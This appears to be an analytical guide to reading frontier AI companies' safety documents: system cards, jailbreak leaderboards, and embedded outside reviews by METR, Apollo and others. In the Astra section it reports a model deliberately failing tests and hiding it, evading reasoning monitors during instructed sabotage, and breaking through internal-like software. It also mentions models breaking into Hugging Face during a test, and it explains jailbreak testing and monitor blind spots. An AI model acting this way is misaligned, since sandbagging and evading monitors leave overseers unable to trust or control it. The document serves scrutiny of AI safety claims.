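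The harm could come from a malicious user or from the model itself, if it acts against its instructions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists arguments that the company can use for each. Against malicious users, it can argue that they can't get the help they want, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Against a misaligned model, it can argue that the model can't act alone, that its values or its obedience rule out the harm, that oversight would catch it, or that it lacks the access it would need. The company needs at least one of these arguments for each plausible route to severe harm.

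Companies usually combine several protections so that one can stop a request that another misses. Suppose a model's training fails to stop 10% of an attacker's requests and a separate filter misses 10%. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of requests get past both, but if the same tricks work on both, 10% do. OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same requests. This is sensible, but testers can only find out how well it worked by attacking the whole system.

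In biology, OpenAI worries more about repeated help than a single bad answer, because it expects an attacker to need advice at many steps. The greater danger is therefore a universal jailbreak, which works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. In cybersecurity, a user can also split an attack into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several accounts, which a test that judges one conversation at a time would miss.

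Filters and monitoring protect a model only while it runs on systems the company controls. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters and train away its refusals, so the company has to say which thieves it could stop. In 2025, Anthropic claimed strong protection against organized cybercrime, but its standard didn't cover employees with access to the systems that process the weights. xAI claimed to be secure against motivated non-state attackers, and OpenAI didn't say which attackers it could stop.

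The protections that testers attack also have to be the ones in place for users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for misalignment. But according to the system card, this monitoring doesn't cover one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. If Astra can still use tools there without reasoning, the two statements conflict. On another interface, the monitor can send alerts about some requests but can't link requests together or pause the conversation. The monitor also runs alongside the model, so Astra can take a harmful action before the monitor intervenes.

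### Results with and without safeguards

Testing a model without safeguards shows how much harm it could do if its protections failed or someone stole it, while testing it with safeguards shows how hard it is to get harmful help from the product. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish both sets of results, and found that most published only one.

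They demonstrated the difference on models that are now old. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon, GPT-4o complied with about half, and the other two with fewer than 15%. A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought GPT-4o and o1 equally dangerous. The compliance rates show that o1 was much less willing to help, but not that it knew much more than Claude and so would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed.

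Refusals can make a dangerous model look incapable. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra got 38 of 60 questions right, or 63%, which is below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. But Astra had refused or only partly answered 16 of the others. Counting those 16 as correct raises the score to 90%. That is an upper limit, since Astra might have got some of them wrong, but the 63% alone would have been misleading.

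A low score on a capability test with the safeguards on doesn't prove that the safeguards work. Ordinary test questions make a request openly, and a real attacker would disguise it. OpenAI's policy calls rerunning capability tests on the protected model "flawed" and replaces it with separate tests of each safeguard.

The two figures can be far apart, as Astra's cyber results show. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of an attack on a software flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's looser setting for approved security professionals. The standard safeguards therefore block nearly all open requests of this kind. The 92% shows what an attacker could gain by taking over an approved account, a risk OpenAI includes in its analysis.

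### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. It did so as a precaution, without having established that the model was that capable. The Midas Project, a watchdog, complained about the release, and its complaint depends partly on the layout of a table in OpenAI's policy. The column of required safeguards includes protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. The column beside it, which describes the risk, refers to cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's reading fits the safeguards column better, while OpenAI's relies on the risk column.

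Six months later, OpenAI had a more capable model, Astra, and warned that it could not rule out Critical capability in it. Three weeks after that warning, on 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back, and four days later it declared the Critical threshold met.

The evidence for declaring Astra Critical was mixed. OpenAI's experts watched it attack a widely used browser without giving it any ideas. It took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt it to the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. But Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the company's seven hardest challenges. Declaring the model Critical was the cautious choice, because a mistaken Critical rating leads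 to stronger protections than necessary.

The table compares the main requirements in the policy with what OpenAI published by Astra's release on 3 September.

| Policy | Published record |
|---|---|
| Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards and security | Some training and non-compliant work paused; smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| OpenAI "expects" to update the policy before any model reaches Critical | Astra declared Critical while the update was still in progress |
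| For each safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and a level it must reach | Many test results, usually compared with older models; no stated pass marks |
| Internal report on the routes to harm, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the report's limitations | Public summary covering the routes, the safeguards and some limitations; no estimate of the remaining risk |
| Security controls, with regular outside audits, for any model at High | Two paragraphs that list types of control; no audit results and no statement of which attackers they would stop |

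Whether OpenAI complied with the first requirement depends on what counts as specifying a standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out new rules on isolation and monitoring, and stated that many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. If those rules were the Critical standard, work that met them could continue. But the published policy describes only the High standard in detail. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that safeguards at the Critical level must "robustly prevent" malicious use and "rapidly detect and contain" dangerous actions by the model, but this wording is too general for an outsider to test a system against.

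OpenAI attributed the two-week training pause partly to the Hugging Face break-in, so the pause isn't clear evidence that the threshold rule worked. The delays, which OpenAI says were expensive, show that the company was willing to slow down, but not that it followed its own rule.

### Evidence that Astra's safeguards work

Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks when only the model's own training could stop them, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also reports attacks on the complete system. Its own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks, and OpenAI then took steps to block them. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Those criteria consider both how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how much it weakens the model.

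OpenAI's searchers could see Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules for the safeguards. The outside firms had less access, though they could see which layer had blocked a request. It is unclear from the card whether the firms started before or after OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks it had found. If they started before, they missed weaknesses that existed, but if they started after, their result is some evidence that the fixes worked.

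OpenAI's policy suggests measuring robustness by how often attackers succeed relative to the resources they spend. The company reports that one part of its search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), but not how many it found. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, ten jailbreaks would have cost $20,000 each, and a thousand would have cost $200 each. A cost of $20,000 would be a serious obstacle for a lone attacker, but $200 would not.

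Astra scored lower in an outside biology test than in OpenAI's own. OpenAI found that Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous biology requests in its test and 97% of those with both harmful and legitimate uses. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards, which refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol. The two groups used different requests, and the answers that got through in SecureBio's test may not all have been dangerous. Even so, a reader who saw only the 99.8% would have too much confidence in the safeguards.

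The case that the safeguards are sufficient against misalignment is weaker. OpenAI can't argue that Astra is unable to act alone, since that ability is part of why it is rated Critical. OpenAI's policy also requires the safeguards to withstand any ability to undermine them that testers find, and testers found one. When OpenAI told Astra to fail questions on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of these failures, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. On software tasks, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught 2.1%. Failing a test is different from hacking a network, but Astra could also sometimes evade the monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

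OpenAI replies that Astra did this under instruction, and that it respects restrictions better than Sol when left alone. The safety case therefore depends heavily on Astra behaving well, because the monitoring is least reliable when it doesn't. Astra also broke through 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally, while Sol broke through one. OpenAI says other layers of protection surround this software, but that is reassuring only if those layers are much stronger.

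Restricted access limits the damage from some of these weaknesses. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work, with Daybreak Blue to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported that the standard safeguards were strict enough that they might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI plans to reduce these interruptions and give more defenders access, so the launch results may overstate later protection.

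### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tested the safeguards of four companies' models under the same conditions. It ran 1,500 attacks against each model, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. It assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from publicly known techniques, and experts guided the design of the other 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area.

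| Model | Found by random attacks | Found by expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The difference between the two pairs is far too large to be chance. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, reports that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varies more than a hundredfold. If one model refuses, an attacker can try another, so strong safeguards at two companies don't prevent attackers from getting dangerous help.

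Sol's result also shows why it matters which layers a test includes. In OpenAI's fixed test of the model alone, Sol refused only 5.8% of one set of biology jailbreaks and 10.3% of another. Those prompts target OpenAI's earlier models, so the rates exaggerate the weakness. Even so, a reader who knew only those rates would not have expected Sol to withstand all of FAR.AI's attacks with its safeguards on. Much of that resistance probably came from the filters around the model.

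Finding no jailbreaks puts a minimum on the effort an attacker needs, but doesn't guarantee that none exist. By the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 random attacks are compatible with a success rate as high as about 0.3%, and that limit applies only to attacks assembled in the same way. Skill matters more than the number of attempts. If each attack counts once, about 6% of the random attacks on Grok worked, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. A more skilled team might therefore succeed where FAR.AI's experts failed, and a criminal group could spend much more than $14,200.

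FAR.AI also left out more complex attacks that adapt as they go, and including them could have changed the result. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), the success rates of single-message attacks and attacks over longer conversations differed by about 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by about 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. A model's resistance to one kind of attack is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to the other.

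The comparison doesn't measure how useful the harmful answers would have been to an attacker, and its costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software. It also came out before Astra, so it can't confirm OpenAI's claims about that model. At most, it is evidence that OpenAI could build strong filters for the previous model.

In August, F5 Labs gave Claude Fable 5 the best security score in its ranking, 98.01, and Grok 4.5 the worst, 45.20. F5 and Cisco, which also has a public ranking, sell security products, and they may win customers if people think the models' own protections are weak. FAR.AI doesn't have this commercial motive, but it has worked with the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists FAR.AI among the groups that tested a developer's models before release. Agreement between groups with different interests is more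 convincing than either one's result alone. A reader should also check whether any of the companies in a ranking pay the group that produces it.

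## What outside reviewers can see and say

Outside reviewers who use only public documents can publish what they like, but they see little. Reviewers who sign an agreement with a company may get access to its internal models, records and staff, but the agreement can limit what they publish. Readers need to know which limit applies before they give weight to a reviewer's verdict.

### Grades based on public documents

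The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 from policies, system cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven independent experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains closest to their fields. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, with an A+ worth 4.3 points and an F worth none.

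The table gives the overall grades and the three domains that bear most directly on the documents a company publishes.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | D− | D |
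| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D− |

The risk assessment grade is more useful than the overall grade for judging how well a company tests its models. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation, uplift studies, outside review, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead. Anthropic's overall lead comes from the other five domains, which include whistleblowing and military use. xAI did better on risk assessment than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both scored higher overall.

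Letter grades can make a small difference look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter edition to a C in the summer edition with a score of 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five experts graded a domain, changing one expert's grade from a C to a B− (0.7 points) would have raised OpenAI's average in that domain by 0.14 and its overall score by about 0.023, enough to keep the C+.

The institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume that their official documents are truthful. It acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. An F for risk assessment could mean that a company ran bad tests, ran no tests, or published nothing about its tests. The index doesn't assess some subjects, such as spending on security for model weights, because companies disclose so little about them. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. Answering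 it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company can lose credit in that domain for not responding, which has little to do with safety.

*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a LessWrong post, describes a dilemma for reviewers when a company discloses little. If they grade the company on their best guess, one with unusually bad practices gains by staying silent. If they mark it down for its silence, the grade is no longer a best estimate of the danger, and the company can dismiss it as uninformed. A low grade for a secretive company is therefore best read partly as a judgment on its secrecy.

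The index also only covers evidence up to early June, the month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's narrow lead in risk assessment therefore doesn't reflect that failure.

### Six questions about private access

A reviewer with private access can check whether a company's public argument matches its internal evidence. How much the review is worth depends on the answers to six questions:

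- **Which model and data did the reviewer see?** A reviewer who tests only the public version can't judge a stronger model that the company uses internally, and one who reads only documents chosen by the company may miss what it left out.
- **How long did the reviewer have?** A few days may be enough to check one claim, but not to search a company's records for problems that nobody has reported.
- **Who paid?** Free access to models and other business with the company can create a conflict of interest even when the company pays no fee.
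- **Who could redact the report?** It matters whether the company could remove only narrow categories of secrets or any evidence it considered confidential.
- **Who could stop publication?** If ten companies each commission a review and four reviewers find serious problems, companies with a veto could leave the public with six favourable reports.
- **Does the report declare its redactions?** Readers can allow for a gap that they know about.

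The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows why outside reviewers need enough time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit examined the incident inside OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Their findings may still be right, but another week might have let people check more of the agents' work. Mother Jones discloses its own conflict of interest, which is that its parent organization has sued OpenAI.

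METR accepts no compensation for any of its evaluations or reviews, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and free tokens, which it also uses for its own research. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A dispute with a company would therefore threaten METR's access more than its income.

### METR's review of a pilot risk report

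In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot risk report arguing that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models carrying out sabotage that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions. METR followed up on the arguments and obtained additional non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation. That October, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), with an appendix describing the review process.

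Because METR had both drafts, it could judge the redactions by what they concealed. It found that the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified the redactions on balance, and that Anthropic had marked them accurately in the public version. A reader with only the public report could not have checked either finding.

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion but called parts of the reasoning imprecise and possibly overconfident. The published criticism is some evidence that Anthropic didn't dictate the verdict. But METR was reviewing Anthropic's argument about one kind of risk, a narrower job than looking for the company's most serious problems.

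Both the report and the review went through several revisions as the two organizations exchanged comments. This probably improved the report, but readers see a version that METR had already helped to correct, so the final text is a poor guide to how well Anthropic reasons without a reviewer. METR has since reviewed other parts of Anthropic's risk reports. For its review of the company's claim about automated AI research, it published both versions and a list of the differences (METR, 2026).

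### A pilot with four companies

METR next examined companies rather than a document. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March, and assesses the risk that AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report.

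The companies had no right to approve that public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation, so this arrangement gave it more independence.

The pilot's exit terms also weakened it. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without METR announcing that it had taken part. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst practices had left, the public report would still have named only four, and readers could not have known about the others. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the option to leave unannounced also gave each company some bargaining power while it negotiated what METR could disclose.

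Companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgment. It says the companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it didn't mark these removals. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this because they can't see where the other redactions are.

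METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and was fairly reluctant to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies.

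Leaving out a claim that can't be defended is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons is worse for readers, because they can't easily learn which of the four companies had the weakest practices. A commenter on METR's post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was true of a voluntary pilot, but a company under public or legal pressure may badly need a credible evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions and wrote that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

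### The terms METR asked for

In September 2026, after the summer's security incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same and give them "employee-like access". But both companies negotiated for significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

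METR published its own terms for outside reviews on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let reviewers publish on time, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Ideally, reviewers would also have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. METR proposed separate investigations of three subjects: misaligned behaviour, whether agents inside the company could get away with causing serious harm, and how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

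In a private interview, a reviewer can learn about a problem that nobody wrote down, or find out which record to read among millions. Being open about redactions would fix the weakness of the spring pilot, in which METR decided which redactions were worth mentioning.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

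Anthropic says the company can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. Readers now have a better chance of learning that something important is missing than they did in the spring pilot. METR also promised that its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

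Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because Anthropic chose METR and takes part voluntarily, whereas a bank doesn't choose its regulator or negotiate what the inspectors may see. A reader should check whether Anthropic can end the arrangement early and whether METR could then explain why.

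Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is at the top. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. Those at the lowest level see less, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest level. Because Anthropic could block an unfavourable review, a favourable one from SecureBio would be weaker evidence than an equally favourable METR report, however good SecureBio's work was. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

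The funding also differs. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, an Italian news report, describes independence conditions that bar an evaluator from, for example, holding shares in the developer or receiving funding from it. Accenture seems to fail the funding condition, unless Anthropic applies it only to evaluators with METR's kind of access. Accenture has more to lose from a harsh report than METR does, though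 it may still do careful work.

### What OpenAI changed

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The table draws on that announcement and the assessors' statements, many of which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff it can talk to freely |
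| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second study, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Training runs and unwanted behaviour, through analysis of models' inner workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

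The assessors can see more than most earlier outside testers could. Depending on the project, OpenAI gives them unreleased models, saved versions from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring records. With these, an assessor can investigate why a model behaves as it does, as well as whether it fails a test.

Apollo's terms also have some good features. It will publish two reports, which will list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

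The rule on conversations is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Such refusals are worth looking for because they may be the only public sign of what an employee said.

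These terms fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could see the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. This rules out the private interviews METR had asked for, at least with those employees. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's project is narrower than METR had proposed.

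OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Six weeks with selected materials still falls short of employee-like access, though starting small is sensible for a pilot. In its announcement, OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under September's White House accord. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge.

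Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policy. This may be the most important omission for readers of system cards. Outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI met all its own requirements for Astra, and Illinois won't require independent compliance audits until 2028.

Three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation objected that the arrangement would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. OpenAI had recently fired them, and according to Mowshowitz, its stated reason was the way they had shared information in an outside safety collaboration. They have a grievance, but they also know the process from the inside. The firings, whether or not they were justified, may make other employees more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

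### Standards for describing the reviewer

Readers can apply the six questions only if reports answer them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report include a standard description of the reviewer's position. An audit card covers who the evaluators are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also gives the reasons for their choices, their assumptions and the limits of their findings. It can be a section of a system card instead of a separate document.

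One study scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they covered each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators examined, but only 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. Only three reports, all from AI developers, had any information on selection and payment. The reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had none. Outside evaluators therefore left out the facts readers need to judge their independence.

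Like STREAM grades, these scores measure disclosure, not quality. The survey is also old now. METR's account of its 2026 pilot is much fuller than the reports in the sample, and includes admissions about the silent exit and METR's relationships with companies.

Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, and METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). A claim that a review met AEF-1 would be useful, but the report should still give the details, especially when the reviewers helped write the standard.

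According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, an organization launched in January 2026 by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels of assurance for audits. AVERI argues in its framework that credible audits depend on deep and secure access to non-public information. Agreed levels would help readers because "independently assessed" can now describe anything from a few days with a company's documents to months inside its offices.

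Even when the reviewer is fully described, readers still have to rely on the reviewer's judgment. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a poor basis for safety standards, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Experts could reasonably disagree about the same private evidence. The LessWrong post uses the term "evidence-laundering" for a reassuring report based on private facts that it doesn't reveal.

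## One claim followed through all the documents

Anthropic has claimed several times that its models haven't reached its policy's threshold for automating AI research. This section follows that claim because its public record is unusually full. The claim appears in system cards and in both of the company's risk reports, and METR has reviewed it twice with access to non-public evidence. Few claims in a system card get this much scrutiny, so readers should expect to be able to check most others less thoroughly.

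The claim matters because if a model does much of the work of building its successor, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone is prepared for them.

### The threshold and its wording

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's researchers at an acceptable cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles with a large contribution from automated research.

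Anthropic based the claim on different questions at different times. In February 2026, it asked staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher. The survey's title referred to "ASL 4", or AI Safety Level 4, a level on the scale its policy then used. In that month's risk report, Anthropic made the broader claim that Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to "fully automate" research in key fields. By August the company was discussing whether AI had doubled the speed of its research.

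Anthropic also revised the threshold twice between February and July, so a reader can't assume that "not reached" means the same thing in February and August. A model that makes every researcher much faster could double the pace of progress without being able to replace even the most junior of them.

### Sixteen answers in February

Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) describes the survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it.

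Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and wrote in the system card that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the risk report, it wrote that none of the participants believed that Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that the accurate summary would be 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer.

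One missing answer changes little. The bigger problem is that the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance, they would have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the threshold had been met. A 40% chance would be a poor basis for calling the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

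The sample was also small. Even if fifteen people chosen at random all gave the same answer, up to about 18% of staff could disagree (the 95% upper limit). METR considered this a minor issue and asked Anthropic to report what access the participants had to the model and for how long.

The way Anthropic asked may have encouraged reassuring answers. At the start of the survey, Anthropic told staff that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the higher safety level. The crucial question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic then followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. Checking that they had understood the question was reasonable, but some of the other eleven might also have misunderstood it and, if asked, changed their answers in the opposite direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic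 had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Better wording would not have solved everything. Running randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made METR doubt that people can judge such effects accurately. It especially doubted that they could judge the best performance anyone might get from a model they had hardly used.

METR also pointed out a gap in Anthropic's argument that no survey could fill. Ruling out full automation of AI research doesn't rule out the danger. Progress could still become much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people chose the direction of the research. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in other fields, such as weapons research, but wanted an argument for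 that assumption.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. Much of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared after Anthropic released the model, so that evidence could not have justified the release. METR's agreement also didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by the time METR finished its review.

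### What a reader could have found alone

Anyone who read the system card and the risk report together could see some of these flaws. Others became known only because Anthropic gave METR the questionnaire and answered its questions.

| Flaw | Could an outsider have found it? |
|---|---|
| Only 16 people took part | Yes |
| Five first gave other answers, and Anthropic followed up with those five | Yes, in the system card |
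| Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a large acceleration | Yes, from the argument itself |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research provides early warning for other fields | Yes, from the argument itself |
| One person never directly answered | No, Anthropic told METR privately |
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | No, this needed the questionnaire |
| The title and labels may have influenced answers | No, this needed the questionnaire |
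| The question assumed only "modest" software improvements, but the risk report left out that word | No, this needed the questionnaire |

A careful outsider could therefore have found the holes in the reasoning, but not most of the faults in the survey. The system card did contain a strong hint of those faults, since almost a third of the participants changed or clarified their answers after a private conversation. When that happens, a reader should want to see the question and the possible answers, and should give the survey little weight if the company doesn't publish them.

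METR's review supplied much of what was missing. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted sensitive information from it, but did neither. METR could therefore quote the survey, and readers can judge whether the wording was as leading as METR thought. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and restore the word "modest", and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

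By the time Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, the claim was much less secure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products and systems. Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast.

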